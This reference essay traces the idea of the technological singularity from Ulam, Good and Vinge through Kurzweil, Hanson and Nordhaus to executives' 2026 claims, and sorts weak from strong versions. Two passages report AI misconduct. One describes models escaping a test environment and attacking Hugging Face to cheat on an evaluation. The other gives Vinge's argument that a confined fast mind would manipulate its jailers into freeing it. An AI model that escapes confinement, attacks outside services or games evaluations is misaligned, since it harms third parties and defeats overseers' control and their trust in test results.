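# The Strong Version of the Intellectual Singularity and the Weaker Forms of Technological Singularity

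## Where the idea of a singularity comes from

The technological singularity is the idea that technological progress will reach a point after which human affairs change beyond recognition. The phrase covers several distinct claims, so it is hard to know what someone who "believes in the singularity" expects.

Two people can both believe in a singularity and still disagree about its cause, its speed, who becomes superintelligent and whether anyone can forecast it. One might think that computing power and the economy are speeding up along a long, smooth curve, that people will merge with their machines along the way, and that anyone with good data can use the curve to predict the date. The other might think that some laboratory will build a machine better than people at building machines, that this machine will far surpass humans within days, and that nobody can say anything useful about what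 comes next.

Authors disagree about what a singularity is. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term. One is that progress becomes infinite in a finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. By contrast, another meaning is the midpoint of an S-shaped growth curve, where change stops accelerating and begins to slow. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, found that writers disagreed about whether the coming superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human. Eden treats these as separate hypotheses because people usually describe the machine as a threat and the enhanced human as a triumph.

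Most of the confusion dates from the idea's first thirty-five years.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress is in Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann had helped create game theory and the modern computer. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its present form.

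Much now depends on this one sentence. Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, so the word "singularity" may be his own and not von Neumann's. He gave no date for the conversation. In a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had rushed the article's first draft to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for corrections. Later writers have read more into the sentence than it supports. Eden, for example, says that von Neumann forecast the arrival of a singularity, but Ulam reported only a conversation about the appearance of one. The sentence also doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam discussed von Neumann's work on computers and automata elsewhere in the same article but did not connect it to the singularity.

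I. J. Good, a British mathematician, introduced machines into the idea. He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory when his paper appeared, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people needed to make.

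In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step missing from Good's reasoning. He points out that a machine better than any human at design can build something better than any human can build. If humans built that machine, then it can build something better than itself. The same holds for its successor, so each new machine is better than the last as long as each does what it is capable of doing.

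Retellings of Good's paper tend to omit two points. He attached a condition to his remark about the last invention, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers and Sandberg both end the quotation just before that condition. Good also argued for urgency, opening his abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrongly thought that one would more likely than not exist before the year 2000. He also thought it would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry", a prediction that looks much better today.

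Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, connected von Neumann's word with Good's machine. Vinge said he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was partly worried as a writer, because a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough that readers could still understand the world.

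Vinge gave the longer statement in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted both Ulam and Good and then distinguished their ideas. He thought von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge himself, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In the 2001 interview he again distinguished his view from von Neumann's. Both expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but Vinge expected it because technology "creates something that is smarter than human".

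This is the first split between a weaker form of the singularity and a strong one. The weaker form depends only on the pace of change, while the strong form depends on a mind beyond the human, which brings about that pace. Vinge's interpretation of von Neumann is the natural one, though it rests on the same single sentence as everyone else's.

Vinge thought a superhuman mind could arise from any of four sources: computers, large computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. In the abstract of the symposium version, which circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he is blunter than anywhere in the body of the essay. He predicts superhuman intelligence within thirty years and writes that "shortly after, the human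 era will be ended".

Readers almost immediately lost the distinction between a singularity that involves superhuman intelligence and one that involves only rapid technological change. In 1989 the writer Marc Stiegler, in a story that credits the idea to Vinge, had a character describe Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. The passage, as printed in the Historical Dictionary, doesn't mention superhuman intelligence. Scholars have also blurred the distinction. Eden concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the mid-21st century share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, but traces the term to von Neumann, whose remark, as Ulam reported it, includes only acceleration and discontinuity.

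### What the metaphor borrows

In mathematics, a singularity of a function is a point where the function stops behaving regularly. The standard example is 1/x. At x = 0.1 its value is 10, at x = 0.001 it is 1,000, and at x = 0 it has no value. A singularity need not involve infinity. The graph of the absolute value function, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, has a sharp corner at zero, and some mathematicians would call that corner a singularity too because the function isn't smooth there. Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function varies so wildly that it approaches no value, finite or infinite. Nothing in the obituary shows whether either man meant it that way.

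The other half of the metaphor comes from physics. General relativity puts a singularity at the centre of a black hole. In a line that the Long Now Foundation quotes, Stephen Hawking wrote that scientific laws would fail there, and with them any power to foresee what happens next. The event horizon around the singularity is a boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. Eden thinks the term came from black holes and not from mathematics. Vinge (2005) gave both sources in the conference slides *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In the physical sense, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

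The original metaphor concerned prediction and did not require any quantity to become infinite. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has nonetheless led people to assume an infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Some versions of the idea do involve an infinity, and explaining where it comes from requires distinguishing two kinds of growth that people often call "exponential".

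Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that grows by 1.5% a year doubles about every 47 years, but it is still finite on any given date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the second 16, the third 8, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within 64 years, and the formula has a singularity at the end of that period.

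The best-known example is about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The usual models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, guessed that humans might do the reverse, because people communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at keeping its members alive. A hyperbolic curve fitted the data well:

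N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The table compares the formula's values with those of an exponential curve that has the same population and growth rate, 1.5% a year, at the start of 1960.

| Date | Hyperbolic formula (billions of people) | Time to the next doubling | Exponential curve (billions of people) | Time to the next doubling |
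|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 2.8 | 34 years | 2.8 | 47 years |
| Start of 2000 | 6.9 | 14 years | 5.0 | 47 years |
| Start of 2020 | 27 | 3.5 years | 6.8 | 47 years |
| Start of 2025 | 96 | 11 months | 7.3 | 47 years |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 5 months | 7.4 | 47 years |
| 13 November 2026 | no finite value | none | 7.5 | 47 years |

For the first twenty years, the two curves stay within about 6% of each other, less than the typical 7% scatter of the population estimates around the formula. By 2000 the hyperbolic figure is more than a third higher, and by 2025 it is about thirteen times as high.

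The date has now passed, and the world population is a little over 8 billion. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Strictly, then, the prediction could not be rejected on the date alone until 2032, but it is already wrong about population, because even a date at the far edge of that margin would have required tens of billions of people by now. The formula tracked actual population reasonably well for three decades after publication and began to fail around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also puts the break in the 1990s. The formula did not account for people choosing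 to have fewer children.

A curve can fit two thousand years of data and still go wrong shortly before the date when it reaches infinity. Sandberg seems right that such a model may describe growth accurately for a long time, and that the infinity marks the point where something the model omits has to take over.

### Terms and scale

AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, reports that AI alignment researchers have largely abandoned the word "singularity" because people have used it so inconsistently. The terms that replaced it are easier to define.

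Intelligence, in this debate, means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that it can be compared between very different systems. He measures it purely by behaviour, so whether a machine is conscious makes no difference. A mind that only runs faster has not become more intelligent in his sense. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers suggests applying the term to a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

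Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. An intelligence explosion, as Good conceived it, is a rapid growth of intelligence far beyond the human level that results from this process. AI systems could improve their successors for decades without causing an intelligence explosion if each gain were smaller than the last.

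Even with these terms in place, authors define the singularity by different features. Chalmers (2012) equates it with the intelligence explosion, while Thorstad (2024), writing as a critic, describes it as a break in history after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents. No standard scale exists for ranking such claims, and the one used here is this reference's own:

- The weaker forms hold that technology or the economy will speed up until people can no longer follow or predict it, and they require no mind beyond the human.
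- The surpassing claim holds that some intelligence, in a machine or in a collective of people and machines, will exceed human intelligence, and leaves open what happens next.
- The strong version adds that the new intelligence will drive its own improvement and soon leave the human level far behind.
- The very strong version adds that this growth follows a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

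The last three make up the intellectual singularity, since in each of them intelligence passes the human level. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, belongs with the weaker forms. Good and Vinge both argued for the strong version. Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales, although his statement about the "essence" of the Singularity depends only on the surpassing claim. Chalmers distinguishes a loose, a core and a very strict sense of the word, which correspond to the weaker forms, the strong version and the very strong version.

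Other writers use "strong" and "weak" in different senses. In LessWrong's *intelligence explosion* entry, "strong" refers to speed, and a "strong version" is one in which the jump to superintelligence happens very quickly. Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs fast and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind.

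## Weaker forms that need no superhuman mind

The weaker forms of the singularity fall into three families. Accelerating change is the claim that technology improves at an ever faster pace. The prediction horizon is a point beyond which nobody can foresee events. An economic singularity is a jump in economic growth to a rate far above any on record. Each can sound as dramatic as superintelligence, and writers often confuse them with it. The test that separates them is whether the claim could still come true if no machine, person or group ever rose above the human level of intelligence.

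### Accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this version famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The book defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it transforms human life irreversibly (Danaylov, 2012, *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*). Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligence, but this definition doesn't mention it.

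Kurzweil bases the definition on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which Sandberg restates and turns into equations. People use the methods of one stage of technology to create the next, which produces positive feedback. As a technology becomes cheaper and more effective, people also put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually stops yielding improvements, and a new method replaces it. Kurzweil regards biological evolution and technology as one continuous process of this kind.

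In the simplest version of the model, the speed of technological improvement is proportional to the world's stock of knowledge, W, and that stock grows in proportion to the speed. Together the two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth:

dW/dt = k × W

Kurzweil then adds computing resources that grow exponentially on their own, at a rate g:

dW/dt = k × e^(gt) × W

The percentage growth rate of knowledge now rises exponentially too. If it started at 2% a year and doubled every twenty years, it would reach 4% after twenty years and 64% after a century. This is double exponential growth, which overtakes any ordinary exponential but remains finite on every date.

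Sandberg questions the assumption that computing resources grow at their own steady rate, unaffected by knowledge. A more knowledgeable society would presumably be richer and could afford more computers. With any feedback of this kind, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil has discussed this with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and he tentatively ruled out faster growth because infinite information seemed so unlikely to him. That unlikelihood is a reason to distrust only the end of the curve, as with von Foerster's population formula.

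Human researchers with better and better tools could produce all the knowledge these equations describe, so accelerating change does not require a superhuman mind.

Kurzweil supports the law with two kinds of chart. One plots a measure of some technology over time on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. LessWrong gives Moore's law, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans as examples. The other plots milestones in the history of life and technology. One axis shows how long ago each milestone was and the other shows the time until the next, both on logarithmic scales. The gaps shrink towards the present, and Kurzweil concludes that the rate of such paradigm shifts is doubling every decade.

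Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected the milestones that Kurzweil re-plotted, and he drew the opposite conclusion from them. Modis found that the best fit was a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, with the present about halfway through the history of the universe. A logistic curve has a ceiling, K, and its growth slows as it approaches the ceiling:

dX/dt = r × (K − X) × X

When X is at 1% of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 99% of the initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. Someone with data only from the bottom tenth of an S-curve will therefore struggle to tell it from an exponential, and could easily project it far past the ceiling.

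Kurzweil's law already includes his answer. Individual technologies follow S-curves, but a new one begins as the old one flattens, so the whole series keeps climbing. Sandberg cites some evidence for this, a study by Meyer and Vallee which found that power, speed, typesetting and other technologies had grown faster than exponentially in the long run, through a succession of smaller S-curves. The answer works well against anyone who predicts the end of progress from the end of one technology, but it is weaker against Modis, whose S-curve describes the whole series. The fact that new technologies have replaced old ones in the past does not guarantee that it will happen again, and two people who fitted curves to the same milestones disagreed about whether a ceiling exists. Modis also objected that the data points were not independent.

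Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, has a different objection, that the milestone chart always points to "now". Suppose a historian remembers one turning point from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago, because people remember fewer events from further back. The gaps between them are 900 years and 90 years. On Kurzweil's axes they line up towards the present, even if nothing in the world has sped up. A historian doing the same in 1926 would have got the same line, ending in 1926. Sandberg makes the related point that people have more data about recent times and find recent events more dramatic.

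Charts of individual technologies have a similar problem. Under exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined. If computing power doubles every two years, the next two years will add as much as the whole history of computing so far. That was also true thirty years ago, and it will still be true in ten years. An exponential curve has no point where fast growth begins, and the bend that seems to mark one moves when the scale of the chart changes.

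Kurzweil replied to Kelly that his metaphor was a black hole's event horizon, not a point where anything becomes infinite. His date doesn't depend on the end of the milestone line either. Kahn (2026) explains in *Welcome to the singularity* that Kurzweil's singularity is the moment when artificial intelligence exceeds humanity's collective intelligence, which Kurzweil puts around 2045. This definition answers Kelly's objection to the date, but only by making it a date for the surpassing claim, since accelerating change by itself doesn't single out any year.

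Kelly has since accepted, in an exchange with a reader on Substack, that the original idea of a singularity "was not about exponentials". He now distinguishes the pace of change from a sudden reorganisation of the world, which he calls a phase transition. He thinks a phase transition could happen any day, long before the singularity.

People can make the same mistakes with recent data on AI. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fitted hyperbolic curves to several measures of AI and got a date in 2034. One series had only two data points and the formula had two adjustable numbers, so the perfect fit was no evidence for the curve. Pedersen found that the hyperbolic growth was actually in human attention to AI.

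### The prediction horizon

Vinge's black hole metaphor rests on an argument about forecasting. As LessWrong summarises it, a forecaster must be at least as smart as the agent they want to forecast. Once something smarter than people is driving events, people can no longer forecast them. This version is not one of the weaker forms, because its limit on forecasting arises only if there is an agent smarter than people.

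Other versions of the singularity need no superhuman mind. Hamacher, whose work Sandberg describes, found prediction horizons in a standard model of an ordinary market. In the model, producers base their supply on the last price, and the amount they supply sets the next price. When onion prices are high, for example, farmers all plant onions, the price collapses, and hardly anyone plants them the next year. These swings die out under some combinations of supply and demand but become chaotic under others, which means that a tiny error in measuring today's market grows exponentially until the forecast is worthless.

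If the error in a forecast doubles every year and the data are accurate to 1%, the error reaches 100% after about 6.6 years. Data ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 3.3 years. Nobody can forecast the onion market more than a decade ahead, even though no superhuman mind is involved.

A horizon like this marks the limit of a forecaster's ability rather than a fixed date. A forecaster in 2026 can see to about the middle of 2032, and one in 2030 can see to about the middle of 2036. The horizon moves forward with time, so nobody ever crosses it. In this sense history has always had a prediction horizon, since people in 1800 could not have foreseen computers.

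The prediction horizon could move closer if change sped up. Prediction errors might then double every month and later every day, making it difficult to plan even a few weeks ahead. This problem would be serious, but it would arrive gradually, so dating its start would mean choosing a threshold. The horizon can mark a real date only if it stays in one place while people move towards it, and that requires a particular event that changes the rules. For Vinge, that event is the creation of a greater-than-human mind. The prediction horizon therefore seems to get its date from the surpassing claim, just as Kurzweil's law does.

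Even then, people may be able to predict some things beyond the horizon. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win. In a passage that Danaylov quotes, John Smart, a futurist who expects a technological singularity, rejects the idea that what follows it must be incomprehensible to people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that the prediction horizon also conflicts with accelerating change. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but if Vinge is right, such extensions have no predictive value.

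### Economic singularity

The economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over the past two million years. As Sandberg reports, a good fit needed only three periods of exponential growth, or growth modes, which correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. Each shift to a new mode took less time than the economy took to double in the old one.

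Farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry then sped it up about another 140 times. Another shift of that size would make the world economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson argued that if each mode lasts roughly the same number of doublings, the next shift should come in the 21st century.

This projection rests on only two earlier shifts, and there are no economic records from the Stone Age. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years also looks too short, since it implies growth of 11.6% a year, several times the world economy's actual rate. Hanson's history doesn't support Kurzweil's very well either, because growth within each mode was roughly constant and a hyperbolic curve fitted the data less well than the three modes did. This evidence suggests that growth has sped up in occasional steps rather than smoothly.

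The farming and industrial shifts needed no superhuman mind, and Hanson's explanation of how another shift might happen doesn't involve one either. In a separate model, he considered machines that can do what human workers do. At first these machines cost too much, so firms buy ordinary computers, which make skilled workers more valuable. As the machines get cheaper, firms start replacing workers with them, and wages fall along with the machines' price. The workforce can then grow as fast as factories can build machines, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to raise. Annual growth rises at least tenfold, and the economy doubles in months.

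In this model, no machine is more intelligent than the person it replaces, and technology need not improve faster as the economy grows. The singularity comes from making cheap copies of these machines. A large enough workforce of copies might count as a collective intelligence above the human level, but the growth doesn't depend on that.

Some economic models even reach infinity with ordinary people. The economist Michael Kremer assumed that a larger population has more ideas, that new ideas let the land feed more people, and that population always grows to the level the food supply allows. The growth rate of the population, L, is then proportional to its size:

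dL/dt = c × L²

This is hyperbolic growth, and it gives nearly the same curve as von Foerster's doomsday formula. A formula that goes to infinity therefore describes an intellectual singularity only if the growing quantity is intelligence.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an economic singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He thinks the outcome depends mainly on how easily people can substitute information for other things. If computing grows by 30% a year and everything else by 1%, total growth is about 2.5% when computing makes up 5% of the economy and 15.5% when it makes up half. Cheap computing can therefore transform growth only if people spend a rising share of their money on it. If they cannot use it in place of housing, food and nursing care, those slow-growing sectors take up most of the economy and hold growth down.

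Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. Capital's share of income was rising, as the hypothesis predicts, but productivity growth was not speeding up. Even the favourable trends were so slow that the singularity would be about a century or more away. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they cannot rule out a recent change, but his tests are still the right ones to repeat.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is more pessimistic. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine raised living standards more than later inventions have. American productivity growth slowed after 1970 even though computing power was growing exponentially, and computers revived it for only about a decade around the turn of the century. Gordon may be wrong about the future, but this history shows that rapid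 technical progress in one field need not speed up the economy as a whole.

### Sorting the nine meanings

The three families cover most of what people mean by a singularity. The table sorts the nine meanings in Sandberg's list according to the test.

| Meaning | Supporters Sandberg names | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, Smart | Weaker |
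| Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Flake | Weaker |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky | Strong version |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Surpassing claim |
| Prediction horizon: the future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge | Weaker if rapid change is the cause, surpassing claim if a superhuman mind is |
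| Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | Weaker, unless the new organisation is itself a superhuman intelligence |
| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings larger gains but ends in a crisis | Sornette, West | Weaker |
| Inflexion point: growth stops accelerating and begins to slow | Modis, the Extropian FAQ | Weaker |
| Infinite progress: the rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any | Very strong version if intelligence is what grows, otherwise weaker |

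The list includes Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, as a supporter. He does believe in a singularity if the term means the midpoint of an S-curve, after which he expects progress to slow down.

### The declarations of 2026

During 2026 several well-known technology executives said that the singularity had begun, or nearly so. They did not all mean the same thing.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said on the *Moonshots* podcast in January, "We have entered the technological singularity," the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reported. He described the singularity as a point of no return at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. His evidence was that better algorithms, chips and data are making AI grow exponentially, which supports the claim of accelerating change but not the claim that AI surpasses human intelligence.

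Later that month Musk was more cautious. He called Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, "just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). The agents swapped tips about automating phones, and one complained about its human, but nothing in those conversations required more than human intelligence.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at the end of Google's developer conference in May that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He told the news site Semafor afterwards that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". He repeated the image in June at a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) event, adding that people would recognise the foothills in ten years.

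Hassabis's main evidence is his forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, will arrive within four years. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes this forecast to his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical approach. He also thinks AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. This is close to Hanson's economic singularity, a weaker form in which machines reach the human level and the pace of change increases greatly. Hassabis places the main part of it in the future.

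Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about the incident and other recent advances. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, about this claim. Jackson replied that the models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, had set no goals of their own, and had shut down when OpenAI stopped them.

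It is hard to say which form Altman was asserting. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presents it as a claim that AI can now improve itself, which would suggest the strong version, but none of the remarks it quotes mentions self-improvement. Altman said that he and his colleagues were living in the moment they used to joke about at lunch, and he offered no measurement. He was more specific in a June 2025 essay, writing that scientists reported being two or three times as productive as before. He called AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" but acknowledged that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code (Fortune, 2025).

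Altman probably means that a gradual passage to superintelligence is under way, which makes his statement a loose form of the surpassing claim. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, wrote that he was wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that Altman's 2025 essay never defines "singularity". That complaint seems fair, since nobody can check whether an undefined event has occurred.

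In an August letter to investors, Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and a colleague wrote that they had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). They distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts" and said they had simply seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new companies. This is accelerating change, measured in business data. They also mentioned that the world is becoming harder to predict, which is a receding prediction horizon.

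Stripe told Kahn that from January the number of companies incorporating through one of its products more than doubled and that new sign-ups rose by 50%, its largest increase ever. The typical new customer of 2026 was also earning 50% more revenue than the typical new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. But these are one company's customers, and the letter acknowledges that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Kahn also cites an analysis of US Census Bureau data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found that one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. More people are starting businesses alone, with AI agents to help them. A count of new firms doesn't show whether these founders produce more than they would have as employees, which is what Nordhaus's productivity test would measure.

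Stripe's founders ask investors to contemplate a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size. This is their most ambitious economic idea, but it is modest compared with Hanson's. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would reach that size in 78 years without any singularity. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, highlight a more immediate conclusion the founders draw from the singularity, that a private company is best suited to such a moment.

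Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most careful case that "the singularity is here" in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much "that it is hard for humans to keep up". Clark quotes Vinge on greater-than-human intelligence to support his claim, but his own definition requires only that speed-up. A very large number of AI scientists no better than human ones could meet it. His claim is therefore a weaker one, about accelerating change.

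His starting point is close to Gordon's. For half a century, he said, countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher's productivity fell. He argued that AI is now reversing this. As evidence, he said that people had used AI systems to propose solutions to old problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and that in many cases the core insights came from the AI. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find candidate drugs, and AI systems were operating laboratory equipment remotely. Researchers at Anthropic were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

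Most of these examples show what AI can do, not how fast science as a whole is moving. A candidate drug still has to go through trials, and writing ten times as much code doesn't produce ten times as much progress. Mathematics fits Clark's definition much better, because people in that field are already struggling to keep up. In October OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through and understand the proofs.

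## What the strong and very strong versions claim

The strong version of the singularity requires a superhuman mind that drives its own improvement and soon far surpasses people. The very strong version adds a growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Most of the declarations of 2026 could be true even if no mind were more intelligent than a person, so they do not imply either version.

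The very strong version implies the strong one, which in turn implies the surpassing claim. The reverse doesn't hold, because a machine could surpass people without ever improving itself, or improve itself enormously without its abilities growing toward infinity. Writers draw the line between "weak" and "strong" singularities in different places, so two people who both reject the "strong" singularity may be rejecting different things.

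### A faster mind or a better one

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. A mind that differs from its jailers' only in speed, as theirs does, has weak superhumanity.

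At a million times human speed, a year of thinking takes about 32 seconds and a thousand years take about nine hours. Vinge guessed that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks, but by then it would have had tens of thousands of years to think.

For Vinge, strong superhumanity meant more than a human-like mind running faster. He could not say precisely what it would be like, but he gave the example of a dog's mind sped up enormously. He doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would produce one human insight.

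The example makes it plausible that minds differ in more than speed, but it is less useful for judging what a fast human mind could do. People can build on what earlier generations wrote down, which dogs can't, and they went from watermills to computers in the last thousand years with brains that hardly changed. A fast human mind might make some of that progress in an afternoon, although physical experiments would still take as long as they do now.

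If, as Chalmers stipulates, a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, then weak superhumanity does not satisfy the surpassing claim, and even infinite speed would not. Chalmers calls runaway speed a "speed explosion" and traces the argument for it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Yudkowsky put the argument more briefly in a 1996 article that he has since marked obsolete. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs with human-level intelligence. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years, without any researcher having to become more intelligent.

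In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considered a virtual world in which everything, including the inhabitants, speeds up together. The inhabitants would notice no change in their own lives, but the outside world would seem to them to slow down and finally stop.

Hutter also found that speed and intelligence are hard to separate completely. A chess player who thinks faster while the clock runs as before has more time to think about each move and will probably play better. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and behaviour under a deadline improves with speed. His two stipulations seem consistent only if each mind gets the same amount of its own thinking time. Someone who instead compared what minds achieve in a day would say that Vinge's fast mind had surpassed everyone.

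A fast mind could also bring about the strong version without being an example of it. It might spend its first thousand subjective years, or nine hours of real time, on AI research and build something more intelligent than itself.

### Surpassing people without an explosion

The economist Ihor Kendiukhov set a much higher threshold. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence. Despite its name, this is only the surpassing claim, not one of the weaker forms. The definition does not specify how machines reach that point, and Kendiukhov notes that the growth beforehand could be linear or even slower.

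In one model that Sandberg reviews, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, machine intelligence rises at a steady rate while human intelligence stays the same. Suppose people score 100 on some scale, machines score 40, and human engineers add two points a year to the machines' score without any help from the machines. The machines pass people after 30 years and reach 160 after 60.

People might still be surprised when machines pass human ability. They notice differences in ability more easily near their own level than far below it, so decades of steady progress could look like stagnation followed by a sudden leap. Vinge said that computers would be as smart as humans, "but only briefly".

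An AI could surpass people at most things and still be a mediocre AI researcher. Most people would say that it had surpassed them, but it would not meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Good's argument seems to rule out a superhuman machine that cannot improve itself, because his definition requires the machine to be better than people at designing machines too.

Even an excellent designer might find little room left for improvement. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, treats intelligence as an approximation to an ideal, such as always choosing the best action given what one knows. He finds it unclear whether people are far enough from the ideal for machines to keep improving on them exponentially, or at least for more than a few generations.

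Governments could also ban AI systems from training their successors. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and they include disasters, active prevention, and a lack of desire to build the next machine. If such a law worked, the surpassing claim would still be true, but the strong version would be false.

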